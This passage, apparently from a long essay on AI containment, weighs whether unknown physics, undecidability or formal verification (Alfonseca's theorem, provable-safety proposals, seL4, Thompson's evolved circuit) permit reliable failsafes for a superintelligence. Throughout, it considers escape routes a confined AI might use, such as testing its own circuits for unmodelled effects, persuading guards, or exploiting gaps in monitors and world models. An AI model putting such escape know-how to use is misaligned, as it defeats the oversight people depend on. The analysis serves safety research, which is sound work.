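This case is not a proof, and some philosophers doubt its theoretical half. Physicists use a technique called the renormalization group to show that unknown high-energy effects fade at low energies. They lower the cutoff step by step and follow how the strength of each interaction changes. For mathematical convenience, they first multiply each strength by a power of the cutoff to turn it into a pure number. Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, asks whether a step taken for convenience can support a conclusion about the physical world. In an earlier paper, *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), she argued that such reasoning does not refute the lesson of history, but forces it to "retreat a level". One reading is that the calculation covers a large family of possible theories, and the true theory may lie outside that family. The torsion-balance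 limits are measurements and do not depend on the technique.

One loophole Carroll lists is that his argument assumes locality, which here means that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles, however they are arranged. A hypothetical exception would be a force that particles produce when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of this possibility and of little reason to start one.

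The physicist Don Page takes the brain example seriously in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020). After reading Carroll's popular book, he realised there is almost no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings, because hardly anyone does fundamental physics experiments inside them. He calculates that a signal might cross the relevant part of a brain between 10 attoseconds and 300 picoseconds faster than light would, though he thinks the effect probably doesn't exist.

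A sceptic could make the same point about computers. A gigabyte of memory can hold far more patterns of electric charge than anyone will ever try, so an AI could easily produce one that no physicist has tested. But engineers constantly measure the insides of chips, as nobody does with brains, and they have found no hint that the forces between electrons depend on what the chip is computing. An undiscovered law that matters in a data centre is therefore possible but unlikely.

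### Lead, gold and the rules of chess

Yampolskiy's example of turning lead into gold shows how far this kind of confidence extends. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus and involve a few electronvolts per atom, while knocking protons out of the nucleus takes millions. Even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary reagents.

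Known chemistry can firmly rule out turning lead into gold by a chemical reaction because that claim is narrow. It does not rule out other methods. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have made gold from lead by accident, when lead nuclei narrowly missed each other at nearly the speed of light and lost three protons each. Nor does it rule out gilding a lead bar and selling it as gold. Known chemistry is also far from a complete list of what chemists could do with lead while it remains lead.

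Carroll readily admits that his claim leaves much open. In Discover's *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, he answered readers who objected that nobody understands turbulence, consciousness or photosynthesis. He replied that those are questions about what the laws lead to, and that knowing the rules of chess is not the same as knowing how to win. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games to learn from. Within a day it had taught itself to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, by finding better ways to use the same legal moves available to any player.

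Someone who accepts Carroll's case can therefore still defend the argument against failsafes by appealing to unknown consequences of known laws rather than to unknown laws. High-temperature superconductivity shows how large an unknown consequence can be. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. Until the 1980s physicists knew of this only at extremely low temperatures, and many thought the limit was about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Their accepted theory, from 1957, was that vibrations of the material bind the electrons into pairs.

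In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 35 degrees above absolute zero in a ceramic made from lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Ceramics of this sort are usually poor conductors. Within about a year, other researchers had found a related material that superconducts above 90 degrees, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach cheaply. Forty years later, physicists still have no agreed theory of what binds the electrons in these materials.

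None of this requires a new law of physics. The electrons and nuclei in the ceramic obey equations that physicists wrote down in the 1920s, at energies far below Carroll's cutoff. But nobody can solve those equations for so many electrons. Describing the quantum state of N particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ᴺ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a speck of ceramic contains far more than 300 electrons.

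The case supports the argument against failsafes in one respect. A team of experts in 1985 could have known every relevant law and still been wrong about how a piece of ceramic would behave. A designer who relies on a list of what known materials can do could be surprised in the same way.

In other respects the example helps the designer. Bednorz and Müller made their discovery by mixing and baking samples, and an AI with no furnace would have had to make it by calculation. Intelligence may not be enough for that, because nobody knows an efficient general method for solving the equations involved on an ordinary computer, and there may not be one. The new superconductors astonished specialists in electrical resistance, but they did not contradict general laws such as the conservation of energy, so an engineer who had relied on that law had nothing to correct.

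### Learning a new law from inside a box

Even if Carroll is wrong and a usable unknown law exists, the argument also requires the AI to discover it while confined. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that it could do so from very little data.

In the story, people receive a message from space at one bit per second. After about four and a half hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message begins to roughly repeat itself. They cut it into groups of 32 bits and find that the first group differs from the second by only 7 bits, and from the 513th by only 6. This suggests a picture with 512 points in each row, in which neighbouring points look alike. They then notice that the picture changes less in one direction than in the other, which would be strange in an ordinary flat picture. They work all this out from a few hours of signal, without being able to ask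 the senders anything.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be considering the theory without yet believing it, and might rank it below Newton's.

Those frames contain very little information about gravity. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame has dropped about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. Any three such positions fit some constant acceleration, so testing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion. Over 22 millimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, too small for any webcam to detect. The AI could not tell from the frames which theory was right, though it could prefer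 one because it was simpler.

titotal, a blogger who set out to test the claim, points out that the video could even mislead. If two apples fall side by side, they speed up equally in the same direction and do not visibly move towards each other. To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To rescue the idea, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lay far outside the picture.

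Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that a superintelligence would readily suppose such a thing, since it would not expect the world to end at the edge of the frame. They also point out that the laws of physics are short. A program that simulates relativity might fit into a few hundred lines of code, and a few images can hold megabytes of data, which is more than enough to identify such a short program.

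The second reply is weak because the AI observes only pixels, not the laws themselves. To get from the laws to the pixels, it also needs to know about the camera, the lighting, the planet and the apple, which require a far longer description than the laws do. Many combinations of a wrong law and a slightly different camera would produce the same pixels, and an AI that looked for the shortest overall explanation might choose one of them.

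Human scientists have run into the same difficulty. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and he again proposed an unseen planet, called Vulcan. This time there was no planet, and the law of gravity needed changing instead. His data and reasoning were good in both cases, so astronomers had to search with telescopes to learn which prediction was right.

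Yet the story of Mercury also suggests that an AI might discover new physics from existing records. Einstein worked out general relativity by 1915 mostly from facts already on record, and its first confirmation was Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for over fifty years. Evidence of radioactivity was also in print some forty years before Becquerel discovered it. In the 1850s the French photographer Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor reported that uranium salts darkened photographic paper even in the dark. A superintelligence with access to the scientific literature in 1860 might have noticed that this was important.

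Training data that includes much of the scientific literature gives an AI such a library. The AI might well find a new law there, perhaps one that explains dark matter. But evidence about dark matter comes from galaxies, and a law with detectable effects only in galaxies would not help the AI escape from a server room. Records of unexplained chip faults would be more useful. The AI could also vary what its own circuits do and watch for unexpected errors. These experiments are easier to run than a search for new forces, and they are much more likely to reveal unknown consequences of known laws than new laws. Circuits designed by simulated evolution have already exploited effects that nobody had modelled.

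### Limits on any intelligence

Even an AI that knew all of physics would have to obey it, including the conservation of energy. A sealed computer with a one-kilowatt-hour battery can get at most 3.6 million joules of work from it, about the energy in 80 grams of petrol, which is too little to knock down a thick wall. But sending a signal takes very little energy, and people may have missed some of the energy stored in the computer. A physicist in 1880 who calculated how much energy a kilogram of uranium could release by burning would have applied the law correctly and still missed the nuclear energy, which is millions of times greater.

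By a theorem of the mathematician Emmy Noether, energy is conserved if and only if the laws of physics stay the same over time. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, uses this to criticise a traditional argument that a non-physical mind could not act on the brain because it would violate energy conservation. An outside influence that came and went would break this symmetry in time, so anyone who assumes conservation has already assumed that there is no such influence. Pitts quotes the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield's warning that conservation of energy is "not sacrosanct", although nobody has ever established a violation. However, Pitts's own calculations suggest that general relativity makes such influences harder to fit in.

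The speed of light sets another limit. Nothing an AI does in one building can affect a place 300 kilometres away in less than a millisecond. This delay is little help as a safeguard, because a modern processor goes through about three million cycles in a millisecond. The limit does more to slow down an AI spread over several continents than to protect people from an AI confined to one building.

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. Suppose that each bounce off a round bumper in a pinball machine makes the uncertainty in the ball's position five times larger, and that the AI knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After twelve bounces the uncertainty is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres,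 which is roughly the size of the ball. The AI then cannot predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. Better instruments help little, because measuring the starting position a million times more finely adds fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics eventually prevents further improvement.

If human behaviour is chaotic in the relevant way, an escape plan that depends on exactly what a particular guard will do next month may fail, because small errors in the AI's prediction would grow over time. Chaos is less of an obstacle to an AI that can watch and react. Good pinball players keep flipping the ball back to places where they can control it, without predicting the whole game. A chaotic system also responds strongly to small pushes, which helps anyone who can see where it is going. A sealed box takes away this feedback, so chaos helps strict confinement more than loose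 confinement.

The absence of any sign of other civilisations is weak evidence about what physics allows. The galaxy is old and large enough for them to have spread through it, so their absence is a puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox. It would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics made faster-than-light travel possible, so it is some evidence against such physics. How strong that evidence is depends on whether other civilisations exist. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in faster-than-light travel and thinks that, if it were possible, there would be a 50% chance of visitors by now. The lack of visitors should lower her belief only to about 5%. It should hardly affect her view of small effects, because nobody on Earth would notice if a distant civilisation had found a new way to send a signal across a room.

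## What mathematical proof can and cannot settle

A new experiment cannot overturn a theorem the way it can overturn a supposed law of physics, so some researchers hope that mathematics can settle whether a failsafe against superintelligence is possible. They have reached opposite answers. One group claims to have proved that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, while another claims that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control one.

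### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, presents the best-known negative result. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose somebody had such a checker. She could then write a program, called Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When she runs Contrary on its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker is wrong. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

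Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They model a superintelligence as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm, that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

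To show that no such function exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which works as follows.

1. It takes any program T and any input x.
2. It runs T on x.
3. If T stops, it carries out HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people and takes a finite time.

Given T and x, HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops on x. Anyone with the function Harm could therefore find out whether T stops on x by applying Harm to HaltHarm with those inputs. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every T and x, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including HaltHarm, and conclude that containment in their sense is impossible.

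For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised this question in 1742, and no one has found such a number or proved that none exists. A checker would have to settle Goldbach's question to classify the matching version of HaltHarm correctly.

### A checker that may refuse

The theorem is correct, but it is a weaker obstacle than the title suggests, largely because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A checker that may refuse any program it is unsure about has an easier job. It could find HarmHumans() in the text of the Goldbach program and refuse to run it, without doing any number theory. If no even number violates Goldbach's conjecture, the checker has refused a harmless program, which fails the paper's definition of containment but hurts nobody.

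Software engineers already use checkers like this. Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets users load small programs into its core through a feature called eBPF. Before a program loads, a checker tries to prove that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. It rejects any program for which it can't find a proof, including some harmless ones, and programmers then rewrite their code in a form it can verify.

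*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Panigrahy and Sharan, shows that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once under strict definitions of those terms, even if it may decline to answer questions. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it always reasons at least as well as a person. An accurate, trusted system must therefore sometimes do worse than a person.

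A variant of Contrary queries an accurate system about whether the variant itself will stop. It runs forever if the answer is "it will stop", and it stops if the system gives any other answer or none. Both "it will stop" and "it will run forever" would be false, so the system must give no answer, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can't answer "it will stop" without making that answer false. A perfectly accurate checker will therefore sometimes fail to approve a program that a person could approve. This is acceptable in a failsafe, though it makes the failsafe somewhat less useful.

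Undecidability also doesn't rule out proofs about many individual programs. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with the search for "busy beavers", which are Turing machines (idealised computers) that start with a blank tape and write the most symbols of any machine their size that eventually stops. When the paper appeared, nobody knew for certain which machine with five internal states wrote the most, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did.

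In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that included many amateurs, settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that the existing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the winner. But whether one particular six-state machine ever stops depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. Proofs about particular programs are often possible, though they may get much harder as the programs grow.

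The paper rejects restricting a superintelligence to programs that are easy to verify. It argues that people would want help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, and that this would require a program that can run any computation and take in the state of the world. However, a simple program can enclose a complicated one. Suppose an outer program lets the AI compute for an hour, reads one cell of its memory, and prints "yes" if the cell holds a 1 and "no" otherwise. An engineer can prove that this program will print only one of those two words, whatever the AI computes. That rules out a long message asking for the AI's release, but it doesn't prove that acting on the answer is safe.

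Turing's proof also concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A finite computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle wait to see which happens. This doesn't help in practice, because the number of possible states doubles with every added bit of memory.

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They expect that, at best, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They also point out that people run billions of programs without proof that a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

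### Complete physics would not help

The argument from this theorem is separate from the one about unknown science. Even if physicists discovered every law of nature, a checker would still have to determine whether T stops. That is a mathematical question, and no measurement would settle Goldbach's problem.

Even a complete understanding of a program would not rule out dangers from unknown science. A program that prints the first thousand prime numbers and then stops is easy to analyse, but running it sends currents through a chip, which gives off heat and weak radio waves. None of this appears in the program's text. If the currents also had an undiscovered effect, studying the program would not reveal it.

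The theorem's proof even assumes that such effects are harmless. It requires that no harm occur while HaltHarm runs T, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by noting that a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world". That is true of a Turing machine, which is a mathematical object, but someone who worries about unknown science doubts that it is true of a physical computer.

Unknown physics could make the theorem less important. The paper relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that Turing machines can compute everything that any procedure can. If a device could solve the halting problem for ordinary computers, people could use it to check the programs those computers run. There is no evidence that such a device is possible, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

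### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that nobody can predict a superintelligence, points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody has proved that controlling advanced AI is possible even in principle. He considers what he regards as the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the control problem has no solution. He thinks partial safety is not enough when the risk is extinction. He accepts, however, that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable and controllable.

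*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing that control would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keeping it that way for a century or more. Meanwhile, the AI would be modifying itself and might store parts of its code elsewhere. Unlike in ordinary computer security, there would be no second chance after a fatal mistake.

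Comparing a lasting safeguard to a perpetual motion machine makes its impossibility sound more certain than it is. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century, but no comparable law rules out a lasting safeguard. Yampolskiy's case rests partly on the history of software, most of which nobody ever tried to prove correct. That history is a good reason to expect bugs, but it doesn't prove that every possible design has a fatal one.

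Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* collects several more mathematical and philosophical limits. By its definition, complete control requires fully predicting the AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. One supposed obstacle is the order "Disobey this order", which nobody can consistently obey, but an engineer could build a machine that rejects such orders.

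Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, creates a more serious difficulty. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the result will be good, and it designs a successor that reasons by the same rules. To trust the successor's reasoning in general, the AI would have to prove that those rules never lead to a false conclusion, which it can't do. An outside checker using stronger axioms might be able to prove this, but then people would have to trust those axioms. The checker could also require a separate proof for each proposed action, instead of approving the successor once and for all. Haider recommends giving up on complete control and managing the risk.

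Yudkowsky, though a pessimist, has objected to calling the problem impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he points out that such a claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the much weaker statement "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but the comparison with perpetual motion is closer to the weaker statement.

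Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, was optimistic on the same podcast because he expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems arise. Koçak and colleagues found that he and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. No theorem about programs can settle these questions.

### Requiring the AI to supply a proof

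In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also use perpetual motion, but to support the opposite view. They want people to build computer hardware on which running unapproved code would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

In their scheme, people first write a specification, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. An AI then writes a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The hardware checks the proof before running the program, and runs it only if the proof is valid. The scheme therefore avoids the containment theorem in the same way as eBPF does.

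People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and they would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Metamath, a system for proofs in ordinary mathematics, has a checker that is about 300 lines of code.

Dividing a proof into parts also makes it much easier to find. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, there are about a trillion possible sequences to search, but only about two million in total if it can be divided into two independent halves of 20 steps. AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2023, which makes this part of the plan more credible.

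Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if no proof of a safety property exists, the property must fail in some case, and a powerful AI might find that case.

If a fully described finite computer is safe, a proof of that exists, because one could in principle check every state. But the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. A proof also applies only to the computer as described, so it can't rule out a failure caused by something the description omits.

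The specification can also be too narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have validly proved that the missiles would launch only after somebody entered the correct code, even though the code was easy to guess.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, turned this idea into a research programme. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound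 on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir with an area of one square kilometre. The water is nine metres deep, and the dam is ten metres high. The specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam for the next hour. In the world model, the change in the volume of water equals the inflow minus the outflow. The largest inflow on record is 200 cubic metres per second, but the engineers allow for up to 300.

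If the AI proposes to release 100 cubic metres per second, the verifier calculates that the reservoir could gain at most 720,000 cubic metres in an hour. That would raise the water by 0.72 metres, to 9.72 metres, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposes to shut the gates, the verifier calculates that the water could reach 10.08 metres and rejects the plan. Nobody has to know why the AI made either proposal. Without the world model, the verifier could check only the position of the gates, not what would happen to the water.

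Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. For this last kind, the paper cites Carroll's argument that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions. The specification would also have to keep the AI system within conditions where those laws are reliable.

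This part of the programme therefore works only if no unknown laws matter in a data centre. Even then, working out the consequences of known laws would take immense computation, and engineers would need data that no law supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues note that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

The highest-ranked specifications hold in every possible world, so they require no world model. No discovery in physics would invalidate them, but they guarantee much less. An engineer can prove that a program, as a mathematical object, outputs only "yes" or "no", but she can't prove that a dam will hold in every possible world, because concrete dissolves in water in some of them.

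A safety guarantee can account for possible errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if the chance of error per step is one in a thousand, and about 99.9% if it is one in a million.

This calculation is useful only if somebody can justify the value of ε. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar sensor fails from its past failures, but they have no such record for undiscovered effects. A hostile AI might also steer towards situations where the model is wrong, so a model that was accurate in ordinary use could fail much more often against it.

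Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people should be able to create sufficiently accurate models too. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while the safety model has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI might also know something that the model's builders do not.

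### What the proofs about seL4 assume

The seL4 kernel is one of the best existing examples of verified software. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and, among other things, prevents programs from reading or changing each other's memory without permission. The seL4 kernel has about nine thousand lines of code, and its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires.

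In the original paper, Klein (2009), the developers assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions), and several low-level parts of the kernel worked correctly. "We prove everything else," they wrote. They have since removed some of these assumptions. According to seL4, the proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

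The proofs also assume, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. They further assume that the code that starts the kernel and the code that manages the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) are correct. The developers have reviewed this code by hand and say they have not verified it formally because of limited resources. Other groups have verified similar code, so researchers could shorten the list of assumptions further.

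Some of the hardware assumptions are doubtful for reasons we already know. For example, a network card can often write to a computer's memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, such as by overwriting the kernel. In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) objected that modern chips do not match these assumptions because they contain many components that run their own untrustworthy software. They proposed to describe real hardware formally and work out exactly which components the kernel has to trust.

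The seL4 proofs have the form "if the hardware behaves like the model, then the kernel meets its specification". If a bit in memory flips in a way that the model doesn't allow, the theorem remains true, but it no longer guarantees what the kernel will do. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the notation used earlier for routes out of a box, a proof can show that a failsafe blocks every route in *M*, the set its designers modelled, but not that *R* contains no others.

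Listing a proof's assumptions still helps. An engineer who reads that network cards must not overwrite the kernel can buy hardware that prevents it. She can do much less about the assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts, because that assumption covers every unmodelled effect without identifying any.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has a similar worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. The case for the Core Theory suggests this is unlikely for ordinary electronics, but an overlooked consequence of existing physics would undermine the proof just as badly.

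### Dickson's critique, and models that allow for surprises

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates of provable safety greatly underestimate the gap between formal symbols and the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but their proofs did not cover the Martian wind or whether a transistor would break during the descent.

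About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If those figures apply, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

He thinks biology would be much harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

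In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly complained that the proposed models of biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. He supports building verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

A reader who replied to Dickson called part of this a straw man. The advocates had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving that does not require simulating a body. A synthesiser could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and reject any match, and engineers could plausibly prove that its software does this correctly.

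The reply is fair, but the narrower proof would not cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to list. Engineers could instead program the machine to make only sequences from a list of harmless ones. It would then reject unknown pathogens without anyone having to recognise them, but it would also reject most new and useful medicines, just as the cautious checker rejects harmless programs.

Other defenders of provable safety have replied that AI will soon make formal proofs much easier to produce. Progress in automated theorem proving since 2024 supports this prediction. But even a better theorem prover only draws conclusions from a model of the world. A proof doesn't show whether the model left something out, so people would still have to test the model against reality.

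A stronger reply is that a world model can deliberately allow for more behaviour than anyone expects, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which the engineers used when they allowed for an inflow of 300 cubic metres per second. They would model people in a similar way. Suppose a guard sits at a console with ten buttons. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence might persuade him to do, so the model lets him press any buttons in any order. If engineers can prove that no sequence of presses connects the AI to the internet, they can rule out that outcome without a theory of persuasion.

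Such a model handles unexpected values of the quantities it contains, but it doesn't account for quantities its designers left out. The guard might ignore the buttons and plug in a cable. A landslide might push the water over the dam even if the inflow stayed below 300 cubic metres per second. The engineers could allow for sudden rises in the water from any cause, up to some limit. This would cover moderate landslides even if the engineers hadn't thought of them, but they would still have to choose the limit.

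Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the AI while it runs and hand control to a trusted backup system if the world model starts making wrong predictions. This could catch an unforeseen effect, but only if it disturbs something the monitor measures before it does serious harm. A monitor that measures only the water level would not detect a signal leaving through the wiring of the gates.

Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the hardware checking their proofs can detect "*every* physically possible attack", but they list this as work still to be done. They suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. An attack through an undiscovered effect might still warm the chip or disturb a magnetic field, which the sensors would detect, but engineers could not prove in advance that it would do so.

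## Experiments in which optimisers used effects nobody had modelled

An experiment can sometimes show that a model of the hardware leaves something out, which a proof based on that model can't do. Since the 1990s researchers have used computers to search for circuits, robots and game strategies that score well on a test. Some of the winners relied on effects that nobody had included in a description of the system. The searches involved no understanding of physics, so they are a useful test of the premise that real systems contain usable effects their designers didn't model.

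### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) reports the best-known case. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and he used only a 10 by 10 corner. He wanted a circuit that would take square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz and output a steady five volts for one and zero volts for the other.

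An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times longer. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the job.

Thompson left the design to a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A string of 1,800 bits specified how to set up the hundred cells, and the computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from the higher-scoring strings, typically making two or three random changes to each. Over two to three weeks it went through 5,000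 generations, or about 250,000 trials.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, it did the task almost perfectly, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then used a program to find which cells the circuit needed. It fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and undid the change whenever the circuit got worse. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output, so according to the chip's logic diagram they could not affect it, but fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

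The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate, which outputs either 0 or 1. But a gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and it can also produce voltages in between. Digital designers avoid circuits that would expose this behaviour, usually by using a clock to control when the gates pass on their results. Thompson's search had no such restriction, so it could select circuits that used any behaviour of the transistors.

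### What later tests explained

Researchers who later examined the circuit found that it measured the length of each input pulse. Every part of the circuit settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stayed there until the input dropped. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output was correct for the length of the pulse, so something in the circuit had kept track of time while the circuit appeared inactive.

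They monitored the chip's power consumption and built a detector for very short stray signals, but found no hidden activity. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy they built from separate chips. They also ruled out self-heating as the timer. Their best guess was parasitic capacitance, the small amount of charge that neighbouring parts of a chip store even when the designer doesn't intend it. Charge that slowly built up or drained away during a pulse could act as a timer.

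They had more success explaining the unconnected cells, which lay next to signal paths whose delays were critical. Changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. So people who knew the physics could explain much of the circuit afterwards, though they never identified the timer for certain.

The circuit was also fragile. During the search the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson later cooled the chip to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, or heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

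Even moving the circuit to a different part of the original chip lowered its score by about 7%. But another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and the search recovered perfect performance after only a hundred more generations, or about seven hours of testing.

### The evolved radio

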